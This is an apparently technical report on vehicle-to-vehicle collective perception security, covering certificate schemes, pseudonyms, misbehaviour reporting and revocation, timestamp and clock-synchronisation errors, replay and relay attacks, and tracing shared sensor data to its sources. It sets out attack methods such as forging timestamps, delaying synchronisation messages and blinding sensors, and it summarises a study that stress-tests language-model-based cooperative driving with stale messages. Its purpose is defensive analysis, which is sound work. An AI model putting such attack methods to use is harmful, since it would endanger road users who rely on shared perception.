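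Digests cause a short delay when two stations meet. If the ego vehicle receives a digest of a certificate it has never seen, it cannot verify the message until the full certificate arrives. If the sender includes the full certificate once a second, the wait can last almost a second. ETSI shortens this wait for the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), in which a vehicle reports its own position and speed. A station that hears an unknown sender includes its own full certificate in its next CAM and can also ask the other station for a missing certificate.

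### The European and North American certificate systems

In Europe, a station first obtains an enrolment credential, a long-term certificate that proves it is a legitimate device. It uses this credential to request authorization tickets, the certificates that sign its messages. ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport systems, describes the tickets as the equivalent of North America's pseudonym certificates. Different authorities issue the credential and the tickets, so that no single authority needs to know both the vehicle's identity and its tickets.

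Manufacturers, governments and private providers can run separate root authorities. A central trust list manager signs the list of roots that stations should accept, and the European Commission publishes the list. A vehicle can therefore verify a roadside unit whose certificates come from a different root. The Commission describes its website for the list as being piloted and doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the data there. The lowest of the scheme's several trust levels is for short interoperability tests and requires no audit, so a root's presence on a test list is little evidence of how securely its operator works.

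Providers at the stricter levels undergo audits. TÜV NORD's *Customer list Trust Service Provider according to C-ITS Certificate Policy* includes a certificate for Integrity Security Services that is valid until August 2028 and two for Volkswagen's certificate services that expired in February 2026. The list contains only certificates that customers agreed to publish, so the expired ones do not show that Volkswagen's services are operating without an audit.

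North America has working certificate providers but, as of mid-2025, had no certificate policy that all of them accepted. According to 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), some providers wrote their own policies, the US organisation SCMS Manager published an initial version, and Canada sponsored a model policy that did not become law. SCMS stands for Security Credential Management System, the North American counterpart of the European scheme. If a car and a roadside unit have certificates from providers that do not trust each other's roots, neither can accept the other's messages, even if every signature is mathematically correct.

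To close this gap, 5GAA drafted a common policy based largely on the European one. Five "electors" would sign the list of trusted roots, and any three could approve a change. Auditors would examine the providers and certify the devices. Under the draft, certificates are not authorised for uses that "could lead directly to death, personal injury or severe environmental damage". Its examples are nuclear facilities, aircraft navigation and weapons control, but the wording seems broad enough to cover a car that turns across traffic because of a signed message, so a policy meant for automated driving would have to settle whether such uses are allowed.

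Data can also reach a vehicle over the mobile network, through the servers of a manufacturer or traffic authority. 5GAA explains that these servers normally authenticate one another with standard internet security, and that the European security policy covers only direct radio communication. ETSI's CPM standard likewise lets the participants agree on their own trust arrangements for such connections. A secure connection shows which server delivered a report, but unless the original signature is forwarded with the data, the ego vehicle has to rely on the operator to identify the station that produced it.

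### Pseudonyms for vehicles, stable identities for roadside units

If a car signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with a few receivers along the road could reconstruct where it had been and perhaps who was driving it. European policy therefore requires short-lived pseudonym certificates for routine messages, as ISO/TC 204 explains. A vehicle holds a supply of them and switches between them while driving.

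Changing the certificate does not prevent tracking if something else in the message stays the same. A CPM header includes a station identifier, which has to change at the same moment as the certificate. The description of the sensors can also identify a vehicle if it has an unusual combination of them. Even when all the identifiers change, a listener who receives messages every 100 milliseconds can often match the last position under the old pseudonym with the first position under the new one. Pseudonyms make large-scale tracking harder, especially where coverage has gaps, but they do not prevent somebody from following a car down one street. Changing pseudonyms also interrupts any record a receiver keeps of a sender's reliability.

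A compromised vehicle that has several valid pseudonym certificates at once can pose as several senders. Two correctly signed reports of the same pedestrian therefore do not prove that two vehicles detected the pedestrian.

A roadside unit has no driver whose movements need protection, and anyone can see where it stands, so it can keep a stable identity. Receivers and authorities can then link its messages over months. ETSI's *Trust and Privacy Management* defines separate message structures for stations with and without privacy. The 2026 certificate format has an optional field for a geographic region and an extension that identifies the operating organisation. If an operator limits a certificate to the surroundings of one intersection, a thief who copies the key can still use it there, but cannot use it to describe traffic at another intersection.

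### Permission to send, but no grade for the sensors

A certificate grants permissions in two parts. The application identifier permits the holder to send a certain type of message, and the service-specific permissions can add detail. For CAMs, the service-specific permissions can authorize a vehicle to present itself as an emergency vehicle. A receiver can then ignore an ordinary car that identifies itself as an ambulance.

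ETSI mentions that the second part could authorise a station to send CPMs in a specific role. In version 2.1.1, however, that part contains only a one-byte version number, so a roadside unit with a carefully surveyed lidar and a car with one ageing camera can hold identical permissions.

Later documents have not added sensor quality to certificates. The CPM permission field can be extended, so a future version could add bytes for sensor grades, much as ETSI's misbehaviour standard already uses a second byte to distinguish two kinds of report that a station may sign. The general certificate format from March 2026 has an optional assurance level, but this describes how well the device protects its software and keys, not the quality of its sensors. The French cybersecurity agency also addressed device protection when it certified a set of security requirements for vehicle stations (ANSSI, 2026).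 A regional deployment profile could require a minimum sensor quality before a station receives its certificate, but a receiver could not tell from the permission field whether the station had met it.

*V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding sensing capabilities to the certificate. In one example, a sender whose sensors reach 100 metres states a range of 200 metres in its CPM and reports an object at 190 metres. A single receiver cannot tell that the stated range is false. If the certificate gave the true range, the receiver could reject the object immediately.

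The proposal would help against exaggerated sensor descriptions, but it would not show how good the data are on a given day. The certificate would describe the sensor as the manufacturer or operator tested it, and mud on the lens or a knock to the mounting can make that description wrong. The certificate would also weaken the privacy that pseudonyms provide. If only a few cars in a town have a certain combination of sensors, a certificate listing that combination narrows down which car is sending. Broad grades, such as three classes of range, would reveal less.

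### Evidence against a sender

The process of removing a bad sender begins when another station detects a problem. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) defines misbehaviour as sending false or misleading information, whether on purpose or not, so the same rules cover an attacker and a roadside unit with a misaligned camera. The standard sorts checks on incoming messages into five classes and specifies what a report must contain for each. Most of its worked examples concern CAMs, but the classes can also be applied to a perceived object, as in the third column below.

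| What the message conflicts with | False own position | False perceived object | Required in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | The position is too far away for its radio signal to have arrived | The object lies beyond the sensor range that the sender states | The message |
| Earlier messages from the same sender | The sender jumps further than its speed allows | The object jumps further than its speed allows | At least two messages |
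| The reporter's map | The sender is inside a building | The object is inside a building | The message, possibly with the map data |
| The reporter's own sensors | The reporter's lidar finds nothing there | The reporter's lidar finds nothing there | The message, possibly with the sensor readings |
| Other stations or message types | Two vehicles claim the same place | A station with a clear view does not list the object | The conflicting messages |

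The evidence in the columns is not equally strong, although they look alike. A vehicle that gives a false position is making a claim about itself. If its signed messages place it at two points 200 metres apart within a tenth of a second, those two messages are enough to show that something is wrong with that station. The authority can itself check the signatures and the distance, without having to trust the reporter.

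A perceived object report describes something other than its sender, and the message alone may not reveal that it is false. For example, a roadside unit might report a stationary car 40 metres ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, with a steady position and a plausible size. Nothing in the collective perception message (CPM) is inconsistent, but the ego vehicle drives up and finds an empty road. To prove the report false, the vehicle has to show that the place was empty at the time of measurement, since a real car could have left in the meantime, and that its own lidar was working and had a clear view. The lidar readings it sends to the authority carry only its own signature, so the authority has only conflicting claims from two stations until further witnesses report.

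Proving that a sender removed a real object is harder still. The authority needs evidence that the object existed, that it was in the sender's view, and that the sender had no legitimate reason to leave it out. The standard's rules for saving radio capacity provide several such reasons. Even when the data are clearly false, the sender may only have repeated another station's mistake.

In an example from Ansari and colleagues, an attacker blinds a vehicle's sensors from outside, so the vehicle honestly reports nothing. Other stations notice that an object is missing from its CPMs and wrongly classify the vehicle as misbehaving. In a similar case, two vehicles can both see a spot, but only one lists an object there. Either that vehicle invented the object or the other left it out, and the contradiction makes both more suspect.

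Ansari and colleagues assessed 16 attacks on collective perception and rated two as high risk, six as medium and eight as low. They gave the low ratings partly because an attacker has to sign the false messages and so exposes its certificate. That helps only if someone detects the false messages, and most of the defences they suggest need a second station or sensor that observed the same place. They acknowledge that this conflicts with standards bodies' efforts to reduce channel load by keeping stations from repeating each other's observations.

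There is still no standard way to report false perceived objects. ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on Misbehaviour Detection* (2020) included an annex on CPMs with an attack model and a list of open issues. More than five years later, the reporting standard defines observations for CAMs, hazard warnings and the North American Basic Safety Message, which plays the same role as the CAM, but it has no module for CPMs. Its module for problems that cannot be tied to any application is a poor fit, because CPMs have their own application identifier. The format allows additional modules, so ETSI could add one for CPMs without replacing the rest.

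### From report to exclusion

A station that decides to report misbehaviour signs the report with its current certificate and encrypts it for the misbehaviour authority, the body that investigates. The report contains the suspicious messages in their original signed form. ETSI says that reporting is not a real-time process, so a car can wait to send the report until it has a suitable connection, such as home Wi-Fi, a charging station or a visit to the garage. A car with little storage may delete old reports before it can upload them. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) provides a matching format for North America, and the ETSI standard includes the SAE module for Basic Safety Messages.

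The authority then has to find out what happened and which station was at fault. Pseudonyms complicate this, because ten reports about ten certificates may concern one car. The authority may ask other parts of the certificate system whether the certificates belong together, but ETSI requires that the authority itself be unable to link a station's pseudonyms to its long-term identity. If the authority finds a station at fault, it can call for a software update, send somebody to repair the equipment, or exclude the station.

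The North American design can exclude a car by revoking its certificates. The authority publishes a revocation list, and receivers reject messages signed with any certificate on it. Listing every certificate separately would be impractical, because a car with 20 certificates a week and a three-year supply would need 3,120 entries. Instead, two linkage authorities each keep a secret seed for the car and derive each week's seed from the last with a hash function, s(i+1) = H(s(i)). The system uses both seeds to compute an identifying value for every certificate, so neither linkage authority can identify the car's certificates alone. To revoke the car, the authority publishes the car's two current seeds, and every receiver can then compute the values of all the car's remaining certificates. The car's earlier trips stay private because nobody can run the hash function backwards.

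To exclude a sender, Europe relies on refusing it new authorization tickets. The 2026 certificate format specifies no method for revoking these tickets or enrolment credentials. Instead, the misbehaviour standard describes a denylist of stations to which certificate authorities should issue no new tickets. Other vehicles do not receive this list, so they continue to accept a listed station's existing tickets until these expire. ETSI does provide for revoking an authorization authority's certificate, but that would also invalidate the tickets of every honest station the authority serves.

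The time it takes to exclude a car depends mainly on the size of its ticket supply. Suppose a compromised car has tickets for the next twelve weeks, a witness uploads a report the same evening, and the authority decides within three days. If the only measure is to refuse new tickets, the car can keep signing valid messages for more than eleven weeks. A smaller supply shortens this period, but honest cars then have to connect more often to fetch new tickets. With a revocation list, the delay after the decision lasts until each receiver downloads the latest version, which may take a long time for a car that rarely connects. ETSI's reporting standard sets no deadline for the authority's decision.

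Exclusion therefore protects vehicles that meet the sender in the following days or weeks. It comes too late for the ego vehicle, which is in the middle of its turn and has to decide within seconds. The ego vehicle can stop using the sender's reports immediately, and ETSI leaves such local reactions to each manufacturer. A roadside unit is easier to deal with because its operator can switch it off on the day of the complaint.

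The early steps of this process are in daily use in Europe, where equipped vehicles and roadside units depend on signatures, certificates and trust lists. Published documents on the later steps mostly describe formats and designs. ISO/TC 204 lists misbehaviour reporting among the procedures that European policy governs, but ETSI wrote in January 2026 that the certificate policy had deferred the requirements for such reporting to a future release. ETSI was citing the 2018 release, not the Commission's release 3.0, dated May 2024. In North America, 5GAA's draft recommends but does not require that misbehaviour authorities cooperate with all listed providers and support one another's revocation requests.

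### False accusations

A system that can exclude cars from the network also gives attackers a reason to accuse honest ones. The report format offers some protection because an accuser needs a valid certificate with permission to sign reports and has to include the accused station's original messages, so it cannot invent a message that the accused never signed. But an accuser can still invent sensor readings that appear to contradict a genuine message. Such readings matter most in reports about false perceived objects.

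Requiring several witnesses makes false accusations harder, provided the witnesses are separate. A single car with several valid pseudonyms could submit several reports that look independent. The authority would need help from the certificate system to link them to one source, and rules protecting drivers' privacy limit what the authority may learn. ETSI's example architecture includes an optional stage that assesses the reporter's reliability before the report reaches the authority. Car makers could run this stage for their own fleets, since they know which models have had sensor faults.

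Honest mistakes are likely to produce far more accusations than malice does. If all 2.5 million equipped vehicles in Europe sent ten CPMs a second for one hour a day, they would send 90 billion messages daily. If one receiver checked each message and wrongly flagged one in a million, there would be 90,000 false alarms a day. An authority therefore cannot exclude a station based on a single flag.

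The ETSI standard calls for "sufficient data analysis" by the authority but does not specify how many reports are enough, how certain the authority must be, or how the owner of an excluded car can object. A roadside unit's operator can inspect the camera and answer a complaint, but a car's owner may not know that somebody blinded its sensors for a minute.

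## Timestamps and the age of shared data

To work out where the oncoming car in the turning scene is now, the ego vehicle needs to know when a sensor measured that car, and much happens between the measurement and the decision to turn.

### From measurement to use

Suppose the roadside unit's lidar takes 100 milliseconds per sweep, and its beam hits the oncoming car halfway through. The car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). With plausible delays for each step, the measurement ages as follows.

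| Event | Time since measurement | Distance the car has travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The laser beam meets the car | 0 ms | 0 m |
| The lidar completes its sweep | 50 ms | 0.75 m |
| The detector produces a box | 90 ms | 1.35 m |
| The tracker merges the box with camera data | 100 ms | 1.5 m |
| The unit assembles and signs the CPM | 150 ms | 2.25 m |
| The radio transmits it | 160 ms | 2.4 m |
| The ego vehicle finishes checking it | 165 ms | 2.5 m |
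| The ego vehicle's planner uses the position | 200 ms | 3 m |

A planner that treated the position as current would place the car 3 metres too far back and overestimate the gap. Even a timing error of 33 milliseconds, the interval between images from a camera that takes 30 a second, shifts the car's estimated position by 0.5 metres.

A report is 200 milliseconds old only when it arrives, and it continues to age until the next one replaces it. If the sender can transmit every 100 milliseconds, ETSI's 4-metre rule makes it report a car moving at a constant 15 m/s every 300 milliseconds. The ego vehicle's latest information about that car is therefore 500 milliseconds old by the time the next report arrives. If one message is lost, the information reaches an age of 800 milliseconds, in which time the car travels 12 metres.

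### The time fields of a CPM

ETSI reduces this chain to two numbers. Each CPM has one reference time, and each object has a measurement time difference relative to it. A negative difference means that the measurement came before the reference time. If the roadside unit takes the moment of assembly as its reference time and sends the lidar measurement unchanged, it enters −150 milliseconds for the car. The ego vehicle then computes the age of the data as

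age = t_use − (t_ref + δ)

where t_ref is the reference time and δ the measurement time difference. With times counted from the measurement, this gives 200 − (150 − 150), or 200 milliseconds. Software that ignored δ would arrive at 50 milliseconds and misplace the car by 2.25 metres.

When the objects from one round do not fit in one message, the sender splits them across several CPMs with the same reference time. A receiver can then treat the objects as one snapshot even if the messages arrive at different times.

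For fused objects, the time difference has another meaning because a tracker combines measurements from different moments by predicting the object's state to a common time. ETSI requires the sender to report that time. If the roadside unit predicts the car's position to the moment of assembly, the difference is zero, which is convenient for the receiver but doesn't show when a sensor last detected the car. If the car passes behind an advertising column for half a second and the tracker extends its path at constant speed, the difference is still zero. An honest sender would widen the confidence values, and the missed detections would lower the quality score, but the CPM has no field for the time of the last measurement.

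The object age counts from the first detection, so a receiver cannot use it to tell how old the latest position is. A car that the unit has tracked for a minute has a high object age whether its latest position is fresh or stale. In the ROS version of the format, a value of 1500 stands for any age over 1.5 seconds. When a vehicle changes its pseudonym, it also has to give its objects new identifiers and report them all as newly detected. The receiver then has to match the old and new tracks by position before it can continue a series of measurements.

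ETSI separately limits the lifetime of the radio packet to one second. This keeps old packets from lingering in the network but does not cover the time the data spent inside the sender.

### Projecting an object forward

The simplest correction assumes constant velocity. The receiver multiplies the car's reported velocity by the age of the data and adds the result to the reported position. For a car travelling at 15 m/s and data 0.2 seconds old, this shifts the estimated position 3 metres in the direction of travel. If an entry omits the velocity, the receiver has to estimate it from the positions in at least two reports.

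The projected position is less certain than the measured one. If the errors are independent and any acceleration stays constant over the interval, the variance along the direction of travel is

σ²(Δt) = σ_x² + σ_v²·Δt² + ¼·σ_a²·Δt⁴ + v²·σ_t²

Here Δt is the age of the data, and σ_x, σ_v and σ_a are the standard deviations of the measured position, the measured speed and the unknown acceleration. The last term is the speed v times σ_t, the standard deviation of the timing error. With σ_x = 0.26 m, σ_v = 0.5 m/s, σ_a = 2 m/s² and σ_t = 10 ms, the 95 percent margin grows from 0.5 metres to about 0.6 metres after 200 milliseconds and 2.3 metres after one second. By then the unknown acceleration accounts for three quarters of the variance, so a better sensor would reduce the margin very little.

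A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers only 0.3 metres in 200 milliseconds but can stop or turn within a step, so the margin of error around the reported position should widen in every direction.

A constant timing error displaces objects in proportion to their speed. If a sender's timestamps are 100 milliseconds too late, a car at 15 m/s appears 1.5 metres behind its true position, a cyclist at 5 m/s appears half a metre behind, and a parked van appears in the right place. A misaligned camera would displace the van as well. An ego vehicle that can see some of the same objects could use this difference to tell a clock fault from a calibration fault.

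### Where clocks get their time

ETSI's *Position and Time management (PoTi)* (2020) defines a common time for all stations, counted from 1 January 2004 and based on International Atomic Time. Since then, civil time (UTC) has added five leap seconds, which atomic time does not include. A station that counts in UTC without correcting for them is five seconds behind, so everything it reports appears five seconds older than it is.

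Stations usually take the time from navigation satellites such as GPS or Galileo. In a tunnel or underground car park, a station relies on its own oscillator. A clock that runs fast or slow by 10 parts per million drifts by 36 milliseconds an hour, so it reaches the 33-millisecond error in the example above after 55 minutes. Ordinary drift is therefore a minor problem for a car that regains satellite reception within minutes, but a serious one for a roadside unit whose antenna has failed unnoticed. ETSI asks for station clocks to be kept close to the common time, but it wrote in 2020 that it could not yet set minimum requirements for the second release of its standards, which includes the CPM.

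Network protocols offer a second source. The Network Time Protocol (NTP) works over ordinary internet connections, and the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) serves local networks that need tighter agreement. Both estimate the offset between two clocks by sending messages in both directions. Station A sends a message at t₁ by its own clock, and B receives it at t₂ by B's clock. B replies at t₃, and A receives the reply at t₄. The offset of B's clock from A's is then

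θ = ((t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)) / 2

If B's clock is 10 milliseconds ahead and each message takes 4 milliseconds, the two differences are 14 and −6, and θ is correctly 10. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the second difference is 0 and θ comes out as 7. The formula assumes equal delays in both directions, so half of any gap between them becomes clock error. The delays are rarely equal on a busy radio channel. An attacker can exploit this by delaying messages in one direction, without altering their content. False satellite signals can also make a clock wrong directly.

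A signed timestamp therefore proves only what time the sender claimed. The receiver can partly test that claim. If a message arrives before it was supposedly generated, at least one of the two clocks must be wrong, and comparing the message with those from other senders can suggest which. If one sender's messages always appear 150 milliseconds older than everyone else's, a slow clock is a likely explanation. But these tests only check when the sender generated the message, so a sender with an accurate clock can still attach a recent measurement time to an old measurement, and the signature will be valid.

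### Timing errors inside the sender

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, measured how much damage wrong measurement times can do. They studied a camera and a lidar within one vehicle, not data shared between vehicles, but the work is relevant here because any sender that combines data from its sensors does so before signing the result.

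Cameras and lidars run at different rates, so the software, without comparing contents, pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is closest, within a tolerance. In one example, a lidar scan taken at 163 milliseconds is stamped 183 milliseconds, so the software pairs it with an image that shows a later moment. Shahriar and colleagues note that the version of the Precision Time Protocol common in vehicle networks has no built-in cryptographic authentication, and that a compromised sensor computer can also attach false timestamps to genuine data.

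When the lidar data lagged by one frame, average precision for detecting cars fell by up to 88.5 percent. Tracking depended more on the camera, and a camera delay of three frames cut tracking accuracy for cars by 73 percent. The researchers also reproduced the attack on a bench with automotive network equipment and in simulated driving with Autoware, an open-source driving system, where it led to collisions and unnecessary braking.

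The 88.5 percent is the worst result among several models and datasets, and it applies to neural networks that merge camera and lidar data internally, not to a receiver that merges object lists. Such a receiver can correct for a known delay of 100 milliseconds mostly by moving each box. But if a roadside unit's own camera and lidar lose synchronization, its CPM may omit cars or misplace them, and the message's time fields will still look normal.

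### Delay compensation for shared features

Correcting for delay is harder in intermediate fusion, because a feature grid does not list objects and velocities that the receiver could use to update their positions. Earlier methods trained networks to predict how the features would shift, but generally assumed that timestamps from different vehicles were comparable. Han, Wang and Liwang (2026) drop that assumption in *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception*. The ego vehicle exchanges timestamped messages with each neighbour. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, estimates the offset between their clocks, the rate at which the clocks drift apart, and the error from unequal delays.

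The receiver can then calculate the age of information, which is the time since the sender generated the data. In the paper's worked example, a neighbour's clock is 10 milliseconds behind the ego vehicle's. The neighbour generates features at 10.20 seconds by its own clock, which is 10.21 seconds by the ego vehicle's. At 10.25 seconds on the ego vehicle's clock, the features are 40 milliseconds old, and transmission should take another 25, so they will be 65 milliseconds old on arrival. Without the clock correction, the estimate would have been 75. The receiver uses the corrected age to shift the neighbour's features forward in time, then weights each region of the grid by its age, the uncertainty of the clock estimate, and how much it adds to the ego vehicle's own view. Clock uncertainty grows with the time since the last timestamp exchange, so the receiver gives less weight to data from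 neighbours that have not exchanged timestamps recently.

Han and colleagues tested the method on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset with up to six vehicles and roadside units per scene, and set the neighbours' clocks wrong by up to half a second. The figures are mean average precision in percent, with a required overlap of 0.5.

| Method | Good radio conditions | Moderate | Congested |
|---|---|---|---|
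| Han and colleagues | 54.4 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| CoBEVFlow (earlier method) | 50.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 |
| SyncNet (earlier method) | 50.3 | 48.6 | 47.0 |

Congestion lowered the new method's result by less than two points, but longer delays lowered it much more. When the base delay rose from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the result fell from 53.6 to about 46 percent, and at 0.7 seconds it was far lower. The comparison with the older methods does not show how much the clock correction helped, because the new method also weights regions differently.

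The approach can tolerate a badly wrong clock if the neighbour uses the same clock for both the timestamp exchange and its features, because the error cancels out. It does not protect against a neighbour that answers the exchange honestly but then puts a false time on its features.

Lost packets create a related problem. *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026), a US study of connected and automated vehicles (CAVs), describes SCORPION, a system that reconstructs missing parts of a feature grid and compensates for position and timing errors. With 80 percent of the data lost, SCORPION was between 3.1 and 7.5 percent more accurate than the next-best method on three datasets, one of them recorded on real roads. With synchronisation delays, its advantage ranged from 1.1 to 11.6 percent. These margins over competing methods do not show whether perception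 remained good enough to drive by. The technique also cannot restore a lost CPM, so a receiver of object lists has to keep projecting its old tracks, with growing uncertainty, until the next message arrives.

### Replay and relay

Without a signing key, an attacker can still mislead a receiver about the age of a message. In a replay, the attacker records a genuine message and transmits it again later. In a relay, the attacker forwards a genuine message beyond the range of its original signal, or delivers it late. The signature remains valid because neither attack changes the content.

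To limit replay, receivers reject a message if the generation time in its signed header falls outside a short window or if it duplicates a recent message they have stored. With a one-second window, a CPM recorded yesterday fails the first check, and a copy of one that arrived 300 milliseconds ago fails the second. The window must be long enough to allow for normal delays and differences between clocks. If a sender's clock is 300 milliseconds fast, its messages stay acceptable for 300 milliseconds longer than they should.

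Late delivery within the window is harder to stop. If the attacker blocks the original message and delivers it 800 milliseconds late, the receiver has no earlier copy to compare it with. The resulting position error depends on how the receiver uses the time fields. If it treats the report as current, the position of a car travelling at 15 m/s is wrong by 12 metres. If it projects the car's position forward from the measurement time, the error is zero at constant speed and 1.6 metres if the car has been braking at 5 m/s² since the measurement.

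Freshness rules do little against a fast relay to another place. The CPM's reference time has a resolution of one millisecond, and a radio signal covers 300 kilometres in that time, so a detour across a city does not show in the timestamps. A location check is more useful, because a station 5 kilometres away should not be within direct radio range. A promptly relayed CPM still describes real objects at their real positions, but it misleads a receiver that treats receiving the message as evidence that the sender is nearby.

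All these checks depend on the ego vehicle's clock. If that clock is an hour slow, messages recorded an hour ago look fresh, while genuine ones seem to come from the future. Future timestamps from many senders at once therefore suggest that the ego vehicle's clock is wrong.

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when vehicles receive old messages. Four connected vehicles in the CARLA simulator exchanged descriptions of the traffic in ordinary language, and the researchers either replaced current messages with delayed ones, which they call relay, or added outdated ones. Over 32 scenarios, the average driving score, which reflects both progress and safety, fell from 55.9 to 42.3, still above the 34.7 the vehicles scored without sharing.

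The study's defence raised the score to 46.3. Pedestrian collisions fell from 0.58 to 0.44 per run, but collisions with vehicles rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.62. Old messages were also the hardest kind of attack to detect. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of attacks found, was 33 percent, compared with 62 percent for altered content. A likely reason is that an old message was true when the sender wrote it. The defence used language models to compare the content of messages with the ego vehicle's view, other messages and earlier ones. None of its three parts checks a signed generation time, although that check would catch many of the older messages with almost no overhead. The result is therefore better evidence of the harm from stale data than of how well a standard V2X receiver would resist replay.

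### Detecting the effects of delay from the roadside

Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect delay through its effects on driving. They started with 278 pairs of vehicle paths recorded at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which one vehicle merges in front of or behind another. They then calculated how an automated vehicle would have merged under two attacks, each timed to be dangerous and hard to notice.

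The first, "time interference", overloads the vehicle's own camera processing with phantom objects and does not alter clocks or timestamps. In earlier research, this delayed detection by 2.5 seconds on average, and the model treats the vehicle as unaware of the other car. The second floods the radio channel, so that as few as 10 percent of messages arrive and delays reach one second. The recorded paths contained no near-crashes, defined as moments when the vehicles were less than half a second from colliding. Time interference produced 251 near-crashes, of which 49 became crashes, and the radio attack produced 188, of which 10 did.

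A roadside system detects the attacks by predicting how the merging vehicle would normally drive and comparing the prediction with its actual path. For time interference, the live version classified 96 percent of the test cases correctly and raised the alarm an average of 1.4 seconds before the near-crash. For the radio attack, the figures were 93 percent and 0.4 seconds. The US Department of Transportation's summary, *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System* (2026), puts the 96 percent in its headline along with the phrase "real-world roundabout data". The data combined real recorded paths with calculated paths for the attacks, and the test sets contained only 75 and 56 cases. The time-interference test produced one false alarm in 37 normal merges, a rate that would mean many false alarms a day at a busy roundabout.

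The method needs no access to the vehicle's clock or software, so it can detect timing faults that are not visible in any message. However, it works only after the vehicle has begun to drive abnormally. Under the radio attack, a roadside warning would also have to reach the vehicle within 0.4 seconds over the same flooded channel.

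## Tracing a reported object to its sensors

Once the ego vehicle knows how old a report is, it still has to work out where the report came from. If the roadside unit in the turning scene copied the data about the oncoming car from a passing van's message, the van's sensors, clock and position all affect the report, even though only the roadside unit signed it.

### A full record compared with a CPM

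With a full provenance record, an engineer could retrace every step from the laser returns to the reported box. Suppose the roadside unit places the car in the wrong lane. The record might show that the unit's north-facing lidar made the measurement, that a technician last calibrated it before a storm, and that the tracker gave little weight to the camera's correct position. The engineer would then know what to repair. A CPM contains much less than this full record, as ETSI's list of fields for a perceived object shows.

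| Part of the record | Full provenance record | CPM |
|---|---|---|
| Station | Lasting identity | Station identifier and certificate, both temporary for vehicles |
| Sensor | Model, serial number and mounting | A number, a type and usually the area covered |
| Calibration | Date and result of the last check | Nothing |
| Detector | Model and software version | Nothing |
| Fusion steps | Inputs, method and weights | Optional list of the sensors involved |
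| Times | Every measurement and processing step | One time per object and, optionally, the object's age |
| Object | Its identifier at every station that reported it | The sender's own identifier |

The optional sensor list in an object's entry identifies each sensor by a one-byte number, which the sender assigns in the sensor description, another part of the message. Because the sender normally transmits the description only once a second, a receiver that has just come into range may receive a pedestrian's entry listing sensors 2 and 5 before it receives the description of those sensors.

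Object identifiers run from 0 to 65,535. According to ETSI, the sender picks one at random for each new object and keeps it while its sensors still detect the object. The identifier therefore links one sender's successive reports of the same object. Two senders will almost always give the same pedestrian different numbers, so a receiver has to match their reports by position and movement.

Messages have no field for the software version, so a receiver can't tell whether two senders that agree are running the same detector. If two cars are, both may overlook a child in a dark coat for the same reason. Their agreement that the road is clear is then weaker evidence than agreement between two different detectors.

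### Aggregated sources

ETSI's data dictionary defines sensor types 0 to 13. Most are physical devices, such as radar, lidar and induction loops. Type 12, local aggregation, is "a system that aggregates information from different local sensors", which may include fusing it. Type 13, aggregation by an intelligent transport systems (ITS) station, is "a system that aggregates information from other received ITS messages". ETSI's vocabulary for automotive data classifies such a system as a sensor, *s4auto:ItsAggregationSensor*, although it measures nothing itself.

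When a sender combines data from its sensors before sharing it, this can hide whether one sensor or several detected an object. The sender can avoid this by describing its sensors individually. ETSI's *Analysis of the Collective Perception Service (CPS)* (2019), a study that prepared the standard, describes stations that share each sensor's objects separately and stations that share one fused list. With separate lists, the receiver does the merging, so the output of one tracking filter is less likely to become the input of another.

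ITS-station aggregation loses more of the information needed to trace an object to its sensors. Suppose three cars report a cyclist to a roadside unit. Car A's lidar measured the cyclist 12.0 metres from the junction 40 milliseconds ago. Car B's camera measured the cyclist 13.1 metres from the junction 300 milliseconds ago. Car C only repeats what car A sent. The roadside unit merges the three reports into one cyclist at 12.3 metres and lists the source as type 13, the code for ITS-station aggregation. This code doesn't identify the original sensors or show that car C repeated car A's data.

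A receiver of the merged report cannot tell how many stations contributed, which of them had a direct view, or that two of them disagreed by more than a metre. It also has none of the cars' signatures. If car B later proves unreliable, the receiver cannot remove B's contribution and has to keep or reject the whole object. It may also be unable to check whether the cyclist was within range of any sensor, because ETSI requires a coverage area for physical sensors but makes it optional for both aggregation types.

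If the roadside unit's own lidar also detected the cyclist, the entry can list both the lidar and the type 13 source, but not how much each contributed. The standard preserves a link to the original message in one case. Pedestrians or cyclists travelling together can announce themselves by radio as a cluster, and a CPM that reports this cluster must include its identifier.

Roadside units in the 2019 study pass on what they receive, for good reasons. At a busy intersection, two stations may be unable to receive each other's messages, and a roadside unit between them can relay those messages. It can also relay the positions of road workers who carry transmitters. Merging the reports saves radio capacity too, but it removes information that a receiver needs to weigh them.

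### Counting one detection twice

Suppose a car detects a cyclist and reports a 0.8 probability that the cyclist exists, and a roadside unit repeats the report. If the ego vehicle starts from a probability of 0.5 and treats the two reports as independent, each adds ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, to the log-odds. The total of 2.77 corresponds to a probability of 0.94, and a third copy would raise it to 0.98. The reports all come from one measurement, so the probability should have stayed at 0.8.

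Combining copies of the same position estimate as if they were independent also makes the position look more accurate than it is. For two independent estimates with variances A and B, the best weighted average has a variance of 1 / (1/A + 1/B). Two copies of a position with a variance of 1 m² therefore appear to give 0.5 m², and ten copies appear to give 0.1 m², although the actual variance is still 1 m².

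False precision can make one cyclist look like two. Suppose the reported position is wrong by 1.5 metres, an ordinary error for a standard deviation of 1 metre. The ego vehicle's lidar then detects the cyclist with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. With the correct variance, the two positions are about 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the ego vehicle can match them. After ten copies, the same gap appears to be about 4 standard deviations, and the ego vehicle may infer a second cyclist.

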